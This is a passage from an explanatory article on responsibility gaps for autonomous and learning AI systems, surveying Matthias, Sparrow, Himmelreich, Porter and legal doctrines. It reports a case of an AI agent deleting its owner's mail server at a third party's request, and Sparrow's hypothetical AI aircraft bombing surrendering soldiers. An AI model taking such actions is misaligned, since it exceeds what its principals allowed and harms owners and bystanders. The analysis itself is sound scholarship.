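# AI autonomy, unpredictability and the problem of responsibility

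## What responsibility requires, and what makes an AI system autonomous

The problem of responsibility for autonomous artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who, if anyone, should take the blame and bear the cost when an AI system does harm that no one intended or foresaw. People ordinarily blame someone only for what they could control and foresee. As AI systems take on more difficult tasks with less supervision, their makers and users find it harder to control and foresee what the systems do. Some philosophers conclude that no one will be responsible for certain harms, which they call a responsibility gap. Others reply that somebody who built the system or chose to use it remains responsible. Lawyers disagree about whether existing compensation rules are adequate for such cases. They all draw on ideas older than computers, and an accident with a power tool illustrates most of them.

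In 1957 William Greenman bought attachments that let him use his Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, to shape wood. He was making a chalice when the wood flew out of the lathe and hit him on the forehead, injuring him seriously. His expert witnesses testified that inadequate screws had let normal vibration shift the part holding the wood in place. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer, and the Supreme Court of California upheld the award. Traynor (1963), in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc*, wrote for the court that Greenman needed to prove only that he had used the tool as intended and that a defect unknown to him had caused the injury.

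If the tool had been sound and Greenman had been clumsy, most people would have held him responsible. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), states the general rule that the operator is responsible as long as the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias bases this rule on control. The operator learns what the device will do from its manual, or from common knowledge in the case of a candle, and can therefore use it as she decides.

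Sometimes neither the operator nor the manufacturer is responsible for an accident. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle drops into a hole, neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, and society spreads such losses through taxes and insurance. Matthias also claimed that machines which learn will cause many harms that the operator–manufacturer rule does not cover, and this claim began the debate about responsibility gaps.

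### Causing, answering, deserving blame and paying

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Greenman's case shows why it helps to separate them, since the court could make the manufacturer pay without deciding whether anyone at the company deserved blame. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on criminal law, gives an example that makes the distinctions clearer.

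Suppose a driver runs into a parked car. She has caused the damage, as a small child might, but this alone does not show that she did anything wrong. The car's owner will still expect her to explain what happened, and can fairly criticise her if she walks off without doing so. Answerability means that people can properly ask her to explain and justify the event, whether or not they end up blaming her.

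Whether a driver who hits a parked car is culpable, meaning that she deserves blame for a wrong, depends on her answer. If she was not paying attention, she is culpable. If she steered into the car because it was the only way to avoid a small boy, she has a justification, since she acted rightly in the circumstances. If her steering suddenly failed although she had maintained her car conscientiously, she has an excuse, because she was not at fault even though she had no good reason to hit the parked car. In all three cases she had something to answer for, but a driver left unconscious by an unforeseeable fit could deny that the collision was her action at all.

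Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The inattentive driver will probably owe the owner for the repair. If she was driving a company car on company business, her employer may owe it too, even if nobody else at the company was careless (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). If the steering failed because the car was defective when sold, the seller may have to pay even if it was not at fault. Liability can also extend to punishment, as with the English offence of being "found drunk in any highway". A drunk person whom police officers carried into the road is still guilty of it, a result that *Legal and Moral Responsibility* calls unjust.

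Writers on the subject use these words differently. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* itself uses "liability" for being open to blame or conviction. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) use "moral accountability" for roughly what answerability means here. They point out that moral accountability, unlike blame, is desirable, because giving one another reasons is part of social life.

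Negligence, a legal term that recurs in arguments about AI, is the failure to use reasonable care. The Ninth Circuit's US jury instruction *6.3 FELA—Negligence Defined* equates reasonable care with the care that reasonably prudent people would use in similar circumstances. The injured party must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The Congressional Research Service notes that defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated.

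Strict liability is liability regardless of how careful the defendant was. A prominent example is the liability of sellers for defective products, which courts have defended partly on the ground that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured consumer.

Criminal intent, or *mens rea*, is the guilty state of mind that prosecutors must prove for most serious crimes. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) ranks its forms from highest to lowest as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Someone who throws a glass from a rooftop to hit a rival fan acts purposefully, but if they leave it on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that it will fall on somebody, they act recklessly.

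### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise in a way that affected the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what might result. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) lists three conditions because it separates influence over the outcome from freedom to choose, but the substance is much the same.

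Ordinary excuses work by showing that one of these conditions failed. A guest who breaks a vase because a running child knocks him into it lacks control, as does a driver whose steering fails. A guest who opens a door and breaks a vase that someone has just put behind it lacks knowledge. The law recognises similar excuses. Hart's *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* lists among them unconsciousness and mistakes about the physical consequences of one's movements or the nature of the things they affect.

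Ignorance is not always an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes John, who presses a wall button at a fitness centre and starts the treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or overlooked a conspicuous warning above the button that it started the treadmill, most philosophers would say that he was to blame for his ignorance and that it does not excuse him. Basing responsibility for a harm on an earlier decision like this is called tracing. It also applies to the driver whose steering failed because she never had her car checked.

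Philosophers disagree about how much John must have been able to foresee. Some think he must have believed that an event of exactly this kind, a broken arm, could result. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. Many writers also require only reasonable foreseeability, so what John should have expected counts even if he never thought of it. On the stricter view, surprising events excuse many people, but on the looser view a person can be to blame for an event that nobody could have described beforehand, as long as harm of that general sort was to be expected. Lawyers and philosophers sometimes call this foreseeability of kind.

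The control condition also has critics. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who decides to do something while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, because he acted for his own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a long dispute over whether the example succeeds, and over whether anyone could be responsible in a world where earlier events fix every action. Matthias sets the question of determinism aside. Whatever the answer, societies have to decide whom to hold responsible, so his practical problem stays the same.

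### Autonomy in people and in machines

Control and knowledge matter only for someone capable of being responsible. Normal adults have this capacity, and on the usual view very young children and animals do not. Philosophers often connect it with autonomy. Immanuel Kant understood autonomy as self-legislation, meaning that moral agents must determine for themselves the principles on which they act. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this strong autonomy and includes the ability to set one's own goals and revise one's own standards. Engineers usually mean something weaker. They call a mobile robot autonomous if it can respond to its surroundings without continuous outside control, choosing the means to a goal that somebody else gave it.

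In this weaker sense, a machine is autonomous if it chooses and carries out actions that no human specified in advance. It need not be conscious or have free will. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that a system can have a degree of technical autonomy without raising issues of responsibility, even though responsibility presupposes autonomy in the philosophical sense. In a second version of Matthias's Mars vehicle example, the vehicle stores a video image of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to steer when it reaches similar ground. Its engineers wrote the program and chose the destination, but nobody specified its turns in advance.

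Machine autonomy also comes in degrees, and it differs from capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which designers intend a system to operate without the user's involvement, and treats it as a design choice. A highly capable system therefore has little autonomy if its designers make it wait for approval at every step. The paper illustrates its five levels by giving one example system the same request at each level and changing how much the user takes part. A different scale ends with a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that no fully autonomous agents are yet in operation.

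People cannot specify everything in advance partly because of how developers build these systems. In conventional software, a programmer writes out the rules. Matthias gives the example of a program for diagnosing motor faults, whose knowledge consists of explicit statements that an engineer can inspect and correct. A trained model such as a neural network contains no comparable list. During training, the network receives examples, and a procedure gradually adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce the difference between its output and the output its trainers want. The resulting system can make distinctions that its trainers could not write down as rules.

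It also produces opacity, the inability of people to establish why a system produced a given output or action. According to Matthias, testers can judge what a network has learned only by giving it inputs and observing the results. Some systems also keep learning while in use. For example, the software of a lift in a tall office building may adapt by trial and error to the changing flow of passengers. Matthias stresses that errors are an unavoidable part of how such a system learns, whereas people normally regard a machine's error as a manufacturing fault.

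An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or online accounts. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) distinguishes these systems by their ability to choose and carry out sequences of actions without step-by-step guidance. When a model only answers a question, a person still has to decide whether to act on the answer, but an agent may act without anyone making that decision.

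Matthias's rule covers two parties, the operator and the manufacturer, but AI systems involve at least three. The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it a task. For example, a company might develop a program that looks for cancer cells in microscope images, a rural clinic might deploy it, and a nurse might use it on a patient's sample. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles, and each role can involve many people. When so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who was responsible for what, philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that did not use machine learning. In the 1980s it massively overdosed six patients, three of whom eventually died. Software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and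 weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them.

### Understanding, predicting and controlling

People who complain that an AI system is a "black box" or "out of control" may be describing different problems. Understanding a system means being able to explain why it did what it did. Predicting it means knowing beforehand what it will do. Controlling it means being able to make it act differently or stop it. These abilities often go together, but someone can lack any one of them and still have the others.

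Prediction, control and understanding can each fail while the other two hold. Anyone who knows some physics understands why a coin lands as it does, and the person holding it can decline to toss it, but nobody at the table can predict heads or tails. Control can also fail alone. Suppose the technician in charge of the Mars vehicle knows exactly how it works and knows from a map that it will reach a hole in one minute. Her command to stop will still arrive 19 minutes too late. Understanding fails alone when a clinic knows from extensive testing how often its cancer program is wrong, and is free to overrule it or switch it off, but nobody can explain its result for a particular sample.

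Opacity can also come from commercial secrecy. Judges in several US states have used risk scores in parole and sentencing decisions without fully understanding how the software calculated them, in part because the method was proprietary.

Whether an event is predictable also depends on how it is described. The programmers of a strong chess program can confidently predict that it will beat an amateur, but not which moves it will play. Matthias makes a similar point about the lift. Its manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that average waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but still be unable to foresee that the lift will one day leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Whether this counts as foreseeing the harm depends on whether a person must anticipate the particular event or only its general kind, which was the issue in the earlier dispute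 about John and the treadmill.

Prediction and control matter most for blame. A developer who could not have foreseen a harm even in general terms can plead ignorance, and a user who had no means of stopping it can plead lack of control. Poor understanding of the system is a weaker excuse. A doctor who knows that a diagnostic system makes mistakes, and who is free to overrule it, can meet both conditions for blame without knowing how it works. Her difficulty, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use as an example, is that she cannot give the patient the reasons behind the diagnosis when asked.

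## The argument that autonomous machines leave no one responsible

Matthias argued that when a learning machine does harm, everyone involved may be able to plead ignorance or lack of control at once. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons. Their combined reasoning comes to this:

1. Some tasks are too complex for rules that people write by hand, so the machines that do them must learn.
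2. People use these machines so widely that their errors matter.
3. Neither the makers nor the operators of such a machine can predict or control what it has learned to do.
4. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she could control and foresee it.
5. The machine itself is not a fit bearer of blame.
6. Therefore, for some of the harms these machines do, no one is responsible.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, so evidence about machines and their uses could refute them. Premise 4 is moral, so no experiment bears on it directly, but someone who thinks people should take the blame for any risk they knowingly create will reject it. Premise 5 is both moral and empirical, because it depends on what makes a being blameworthy and on whether any machine meets that standard. Matthias hardly argues for premise 5. He says his subject is the human side of the relationship between people and machines.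 Sparrow defended the premise at length.

Premise 2 also rests on a value judgement. Matthias thinks we cannot realistically give up learning machines, because planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis depend on them and most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. Someone who cares more about having a responsible person than about having the machine can accept premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 and refuse to use the machine. Sparrow takes this position on weapons.

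### How the programmer loses control

Matthias begins by arguing that an operating manual transfers control of a machine from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. The operator then accepts responsibility by putting it into use. But if the machine keeps changing its behaviour after the sale, the manufacturer cannot fully describe that behaviour in a manual, and the operator takes over a machine that neither of them can handle predictably.

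He then describes how programmers gradually turned from coders into what he calls creators of "software organisms". A coder writes every statement of the program herself, in a language such as C. She can inspect the program at any moment, explain how it works and let somebody else check her explanation. Every error is hers, and she can find and fix it.

With an expert system, such as one that diagnoses motor faults, the programmer writes facts and rules, and separate software searches them for conclusions in an order she may not know. Matthias does not consider this a serious loss of control, since the programmer can still read and correct every rule. She cannot do this with a neural network and has to rely on tests after training.

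In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the results. If it keeps learning while in use, even testing becomes unreliable, because the system may have changed since the last test. Matthias gives the example of a tower with 90 floors and 16 lifts. If there is a week-long conference on floor 34, the software should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and stop doing so when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so some passengers will wait too long while it adjusts. The engineer has to permit these errors, or the lifts will stop adapting. The rule about operators and manufacturers does not cover such errors.

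Genetic algorithms take the programmer a step further from the result. To find a way through a maze, for example, the computer generates many random sequences of left and right turns, discards those that run into walls and recombines the more successful ones. The programmer does not know which route will emerge, but she did decide that it would consist of left and right turns. In genetic programming she does not control even that, because the computer evolves another program, whose code then produces the result.

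Autonomous agents can also operate far from their makers. When a program searching the internet or a vehicle in space goes wrong, its maker may be unable to see it and may learn of the fault too late to intervene. Matthias concludes that as the maker's influence on the machine shrinks, the influence of its surroundings grows, and these may include a great many users whose effect on the machine nobody can predict.

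Matthias gives two reasons why having a person supervise the machine often fails to solve this problem. Sometimes the machine has information that the supervisor lacks, as with radar-based flight control, or a cancer program in a remote area with no pathologist. Sometimes it works too fast and with too many variables for a person to follow, as with the 16 lifts or the computer that controls a nuclear power plant. Supplying an expert for every machine would also defeat the purpose of having the machine, which people wanted because they had no expert.

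Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, add a non-technical reason. An official who can override an AI system's decision has a career motive not to do so. If she overrides it and things go badly, her superiors will blame her personally, but if she leaves it alone, she can blame the AI.

### Four accidents

Matthias illustrates the argument with four accidents, which do not all support it equally well. In one, a Mars vehicle that learns from its own video images drives into a hole. The technician on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that his method was appropriate, since ground that looks similar is usually similarly hard to cross, and that he implemented it correctly. The vehicle steered partly by records it gathered after landing, which were not part of the program he delivered.

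In Matthias's example, a lift strands an executive for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer replies that the lift had changed its own settings to suit the traffic in the building, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented this particular delay. Matthias accepts this reply, but adds in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", though many of his critics consider it the main one.

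The robot pet is based on AIBO, a toy dog from Sony that could learn new ways of walking. Matthias imagines an advanced version that discovers by experiment that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child and injures him. He asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody. Nobody foresaw the gallop, but a robot running around the flat could foreseeably collide with a child however it moved.

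The cancer program is an odd example for Matthias to include, because he does not suppose that it keeps learning at the clinic. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it gives more false alarms, which cause patients distress and expense. Matthias thinks that nobody can justly blame the programmer, who shifted the unavoidable errors to where they are less dangerous. But the programmer knew what kind of mistake the program would make and chose it over a worse kind, so he cannot plead ignorance. If he is blameless, it is because he chose reasonably, and the maker of a medicine with known side effects could offer the same defence.

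Matthias concedes that makers can predict errors statistically. In his example, they might know that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance. He considers such knowledge useless for deciding who is responsible, because it does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. Other philosophers think it can be enough for blame.

### Which premises fit today's models

Matthias expected that useful machines would have to learn while they work, but most of today's language models do not. Their developers adjust the weights in large training runs before release, and telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. *TFGN* (2026), a technical paper on how to keep training models without loss, states that every leading language model in service is frozen at the last saved version of its weights. Tablan, Taylor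 and Bernhem (2026) likewise report in *Learning on the Job* that developers rarely, if ever, update the models inside AI agents.

One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which the changes to a network's weights as it learns something new overwrite what it learned before. Another is the need to repeat testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, reviews by people who try to make it misbehave and, increasingly, approval from outside bodies. All of these apply to one exact set of weights and are no longer valid if the operator changes it.

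This weakens premise 3. Matthias's best reason for saying that nobody can fully check a learning machine was that it keeps changing. A developer today can usually test the same model that it is going to release, and cannot excuse errors by saying that the model changed itself afterwards. Frozen models are more like the cancer program than the lift, and the cancer program was the case in which the maker knew most about the errors to come. Other parts of his account have held up better. Developers still rely on neural networks, which are opaque. AI agents now do a wide range of tasks without their makers watching, whereas one of his examples of a software agent was a program that indexes web pages.

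There are also exceptions. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer on sessions with real users, because a simulated user never quite matches a real one. By its own account, it can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. With an earlier model, which suggests code as the programmer types, Cursor had to release each new version to users to see how it behaved. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours, which the company calls fast for the industry. Tests can hardly keep up with changes this frequent. Even so, somebody at Cursor decided to train and release models this way. The company also makes each version itself, whereas Matthias's lift changed in the customer's building without the manufacturer doing anything.

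An agent can also change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes memory software for agents, let a model write a short rule in plain language after each task and look up such rules later. They tested this on 97 simulated requests from bank customers. When one model, Claude Sonnet 5, received the correct solution after each failure, its success rate rose from about 25% to 40% on average over four attempts. A person could read and correct these rules, much as an engineer could with an expert system, but nobody did so in the experiment because software did all the checking, merging and discarding.

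Researchers disagree about how soon models will learn continually from their work. Transformer quotes a prediction by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that somebody would solve the problem "in a satisfying way" in 2026, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected it to take more than a few years. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) comments on an experimental model that adjusts its own weights and repaired a damaged version. If companies deployed such models without testing each change, Matthias's description would fit them well.

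A model with fixed weights can still behave unpredictably, because what an agent does also depends on its standing instructions, the user's request, the text it has already generated, and what it receives from tools, sensors and other agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists these influences when it applies Matthias's argument to AI agents. According to the paper, the developer cannot be responsible for an agent's crime because the developer could not predict it, and users and deployers also lack complete control. So an agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible. Elsewhere the paper makes the weaker claim that it is hard to blame any *one* individual. This is the problem of many hands, and it is compatible with several people each being partly to blame.

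*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a real case in which an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. People around such agents tend to treat the owner as responsible, but the agents do not reliably act as if they had to answer to the owner. The paper leaves open who is responsible for the deletion.

### Deep Blue and the limits of prediction

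Makers can be unable to predict a machine for reasons other than learning. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They describe its skill as deliberately programmed, but its programmers could not have stored a move for every possible position, because there are far too many. Even if they could have, they were not world champions. A machine that played only the moves they considered good would have played no better than they did.

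To build a chess computer stronger than themselves, Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its individual moves. They could not say how it would respond to a particular attack on its king, because it calculated the consequences of moves more accurately than they could. But they could predict that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky contrast this with a toaster, whose designer imagines bread meeting a heating element and builds the toaster for that use. If someone puts cloth in it instead, a fire may start.

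Deep Blue shows that freezing a model's weights is not enough to make its behavior fully predictable again. If people want a machine to find better solutions than they can, they can't know beforehand exactly what it will do. But they may still be able to predict a lot about it. Deep Blue's programmers correctly predicted the result, and the rules of chess limited the moves it could make.

A system that works in many fields is harder to vouch for, because it will encounter situations that neither its designers nor its users imagined. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare its designer to an engineer who cannot say whether his aeroplane will flap its wings or inflate itself with helium, but assures everyone that it is very safe. They think designers of such a system may be unable to offer any other kind of guarantee, and that telling a trustworthy guarantee from wishful thinking will require new methods.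 They ask who is to blame when an AI system fails, but they do not conclude that nobody is. An engineer who gives such an assurance has still vouched for the aeroplane's safety, even if he cannot say how it will fly.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an AI system, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the orders were not confused. He stipulates that the system knew the situation and had reasons for what it did. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or aimed to frighten onlookers. A human who did this would immediately face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should be tried instead, and rejects each candidate.

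It would be fair to blame the programmers if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. In that case, the responsibility passes to those who sent it into battle anyway. Sparrow gives more weight to the argument that a system that learns from its experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so holding them responsible would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving their care. The comparison is imperfect because grown children become responsible for themselves, and Sparrow goes on to deny that the machine does.

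Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and he remains responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow allows that the same may be true of a weapon that is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can always predict what it will do. He thinks this is no longer true once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them. The more autonomous the weapon is, the greater the risk of punishing the officer for decisions he did not control.

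Matthias excuses people because they could not have predicted the machine's behaviour. Sparrow thinks the commander may still be responsible if the machine is merely unpredictable, so his argument requires a machine that acts on something like its own beliefs, desires and values. He says the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Many AI systems choose actions that no human specified, but this alone does not give them ends of their own. The agent that deleted the mail server may be more like a weapon that goes astray than like Sparrow's aircraft.

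The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone morally responsible only makes sense if they can be punished or rewarded. He thinks that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would count as punishment only if the robot suffered. The suffering must also be of a kind that moves people. If they punished a machine for a bombing and then learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged the machine. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as troubling as sending a human soldier, the problem its builders wanted to avoid. Sparrow does not believe that machines will ever meet this standard. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient that takes the opposite side, calls his argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

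Sparrow rejects the claim that a machine must be either simple enough for its user to be responsible or sophisticated enough to be responsible itself. He expects autonomous weapons to fall between the two for the foreseeable future, as child soldiers do. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who order them into battle do not fully control what they do. Yet the children do not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment. The difficulty of assigning responsibility has little to do with reliability, since a child assassin may be more likely to kill the intended person than a bomb dropped from a great height.

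Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use them. He argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, because otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin. Grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. Accidents for which nobody is to blame do happen in war, and Sparrow objects only to weapons that would typically have this result. An army could still punish the officer, but it would then be unfair to the officer instead of to the victims.

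Requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow doubts that armies would keep this requirement. Air combat may become too fast for human decisions, enemies can disrupt the communications link, and a country that requires approval will be at a disadvantage against one that does not. Approval may also mean little in practice, because a fighter pilot who fires at an icon that an AI system has marked as hostile depends on the system being right.

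### Gaps other than blame

Matthias and Sparrow ask who deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the gap in blame is only one of at least four responsibility gaps, and that machine learning is only one of several causes of each.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the gap that Matthias described a **culpability gap**. Their example is a car with an automated driving system. A driver operates it, one company makes the car, a second supplies its digital systems and a third supplies the machine learning, which uses data from many other drivers. Public agencies set the standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. If the car crashes, each of them may truthfully say that they could not have predicted or prevented it. Unpredictable learning, opacity and the number of people involved all contribute to this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on having an excuse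 will take less care over safety.

A **moral accountability gap** arises when people cannot explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor cannot give her patient the reasons for a diagnosis. One cause is that neural networks are opaque. Another is that companies keep their methods secret, even when their own engineers understand them, to prevent industrial espionage and tie customers to their services.

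A **public accountability gap** concerns officials, who have a duty to explain their decisions to the public. Case workers who met citizens in person used to have considerable discretion. With automated systems, much of this discretion passes to the programmers who translate the law into software and to the analysts who manage the data. These programmers and analysts often work for private companies, and the public rarely sees what they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain why their systems for allocating welfare benefits in some US states had made mistakes.

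The **active responsibility gap** arises when people do not recognise, or cannot fulfil, their forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. The manager of an IT company may sincerely believe that she benefits the public by making life more comfortable, and that protecting people's privacy or political freedom is not her job. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know that they must obey international law but still use the weapon illegally because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. The gap exists partly because engineers work in networks of companies and research institutions, and may not be sure whether they are there as scientists, technicians or business people.

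Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe Matthias's position as "fatalism", the view that the gap is new and intractable. They reply that bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn, and that systems without any learning can produce them too. Their account is therefore easier to apply to frozen models than his. They also object that he considers only blame. This is mostly fair, although he starts with the broader idea that a responsible person may be one who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. His argument about control does not return to this idea.

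The longer list does not make Matthias's conclusion that nobody is responsible more likely, however. If a contractor refuses to say why a benefits system failed, an explanation may exist, and the contractor may be to blame for withholding it. The manager who thinks that privacy is not her job is neglecting a duty, and her case is on the list because she is responsible and does not realise it.

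## The argument that someone is still responsible

Matthias set aside whether a manufacturer is responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but many of his critics start from that question. They can grant that nobody predicted or controlled the harmful act and still argue that someone is responsible, because somebody had already decided to build, sell or use the machine.

### The decision to let the machine act

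In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) imagines a well-run care home whose manager, David, introduces robots that help residents stand up. Physical therapists and specialists in ageing helped to develop the robots, which adapt their pressure and speed to each resident. One day a resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside. For no reason that anyone can find, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists.

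Nobody controlled the pull or saw it coming, but several people had delegated the lifting to the robot. Porter traces the harm to all of them, both the staff who used the robot and those who designed and approved it for lifting. In her view, delegating a task is an exception to the control and knowledge conditions. She thinks they would also be to blame if they had been negligent, or if the purpose of using the robot did not morally justify the risk. David wanted to help the residents and spare his staff exhausting work, so he may be responsible without deserving blame.

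John is to blame for the treadmill accident because he was careless to throw away the instruction booklet. But if an earlier decision was reasonable, tracing leads back to someone who did nothing wrong, which limits its use in assigning blame.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, tries to keep the control condition and still find someone responsible. In his version of Sparrow's example, a commander orders an autonomous aircraft to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs surrendering soldiers by mistake. He defines control strictly. The commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

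- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would occur in none of them.

A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time controls whether it does so. If she instead sends the weapon to patrol a large region out of contact, she does not control which target it hits, because in a similar situation it might have chosen another target or none. But she still controls whether it is sent to choose targets, and therefore whether anyone faces the risk.

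Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer with two people at his mercy and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which one dies, but nobody would accept this as a defence. Unlike the killer, the commander means well, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The rescue fails, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader wanted the opposite, but she still has to answer for taking the risk. Whether she is also to blame depends on factors such as the evidence she had.

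He states the underlying problem as three claims that cannot all be true: the commander did not control the bombing of these soldiers, responsibility requires control, and she is responsible for the bombing. Himmelreich gives up the last claim and holds her responsible for the risk instead of the deaths. Porter gives up the claim that responsibility requires control. Other philosophers define control more loosely and say the commander had it.

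On Himmelreich's view, two commanders who take the same risk are equally responsible even if only one of their weapons kills anybody, and the relatives of the dead may not agree. The outcome he says the commander controls is also very broad, since it includes missions on which the weapon bombs nothing. The killer knew that someone would die, whereas the commander may have accepted only a tiny chance of a mistake. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a harm can be and still count, and when a commander deserves blame.

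Even so, his argument rules out the excuse that the commander has nothing to explain because the machine made the decision. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical risk of military AI is that commanders will use it as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement.

### What a company can know about 10,000 agents

Himmelreich argues that the commander cannot plead ignorance, because anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes choose the wrong target, and armed forces test weapons to find out how often. Matthias had dismissed such statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee how a particular machine will behave.

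Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI agents, each of which does 50 tasks a day for its customers. One task in 100,000 ends in a harmful error, such as a payment to the wrong person. The agents do 500,000 tasks a day, so the company should expect five harms a day, or 1,825 a year. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of a day without any harm is

(1 − 1/100,000)^500,000 ≈ 0.7%.

The company can expect two or three such days a year, but it cannot predict which agent will make the next error or which customer will suffer. On average, an agent works for 2,000 days, about five and a half years, between errors.

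Matthias is right that the company cannot predict from these figures what a given agent will do today. But the company makes a single decision about whether to run 10,000 agents, and it knows roughly how many people this will harm. It therefore has to be able to explain why the service is worth 1,825 harms a year and what it has done to reduce them. Suppose a cheap second check would catch four errors out of five. If the company leaves it out, it is to blame for about 1,460 harms a year, and each injured customer can say that the check would probably have spared her. If no affordable precaution would help and the service does enough good, the company may have done nothing wrong, but it must still explain five harms a day and perhaps pay compensation for them.

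A customer who uses a single agent may reasonably never think about an error that it would make, on average, once in five and a half years. A mistake that is foreseeable for the company can therefore still surprise her.

The example assumes that the company knows the error rate, which makes the harm easy to foresee. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 100,000, a developer would need to run about 300,000 test tasks without any harm, and the result would apply only to tasks like those in the test. The errors may also not be independent, because if all the agents run the same model, an unusual event could mislead many at once. If errors came in bursts of 500, the average would still be five a day, but about 99 days in 100 would pass without harm, and the company might operate for months before it discovered the problem. Matthias's dismissal therefore fails for frequent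 and familiar errors, but is more plausible for rare ones that testers have never seen.

### Answering for a harm without being to blame for it

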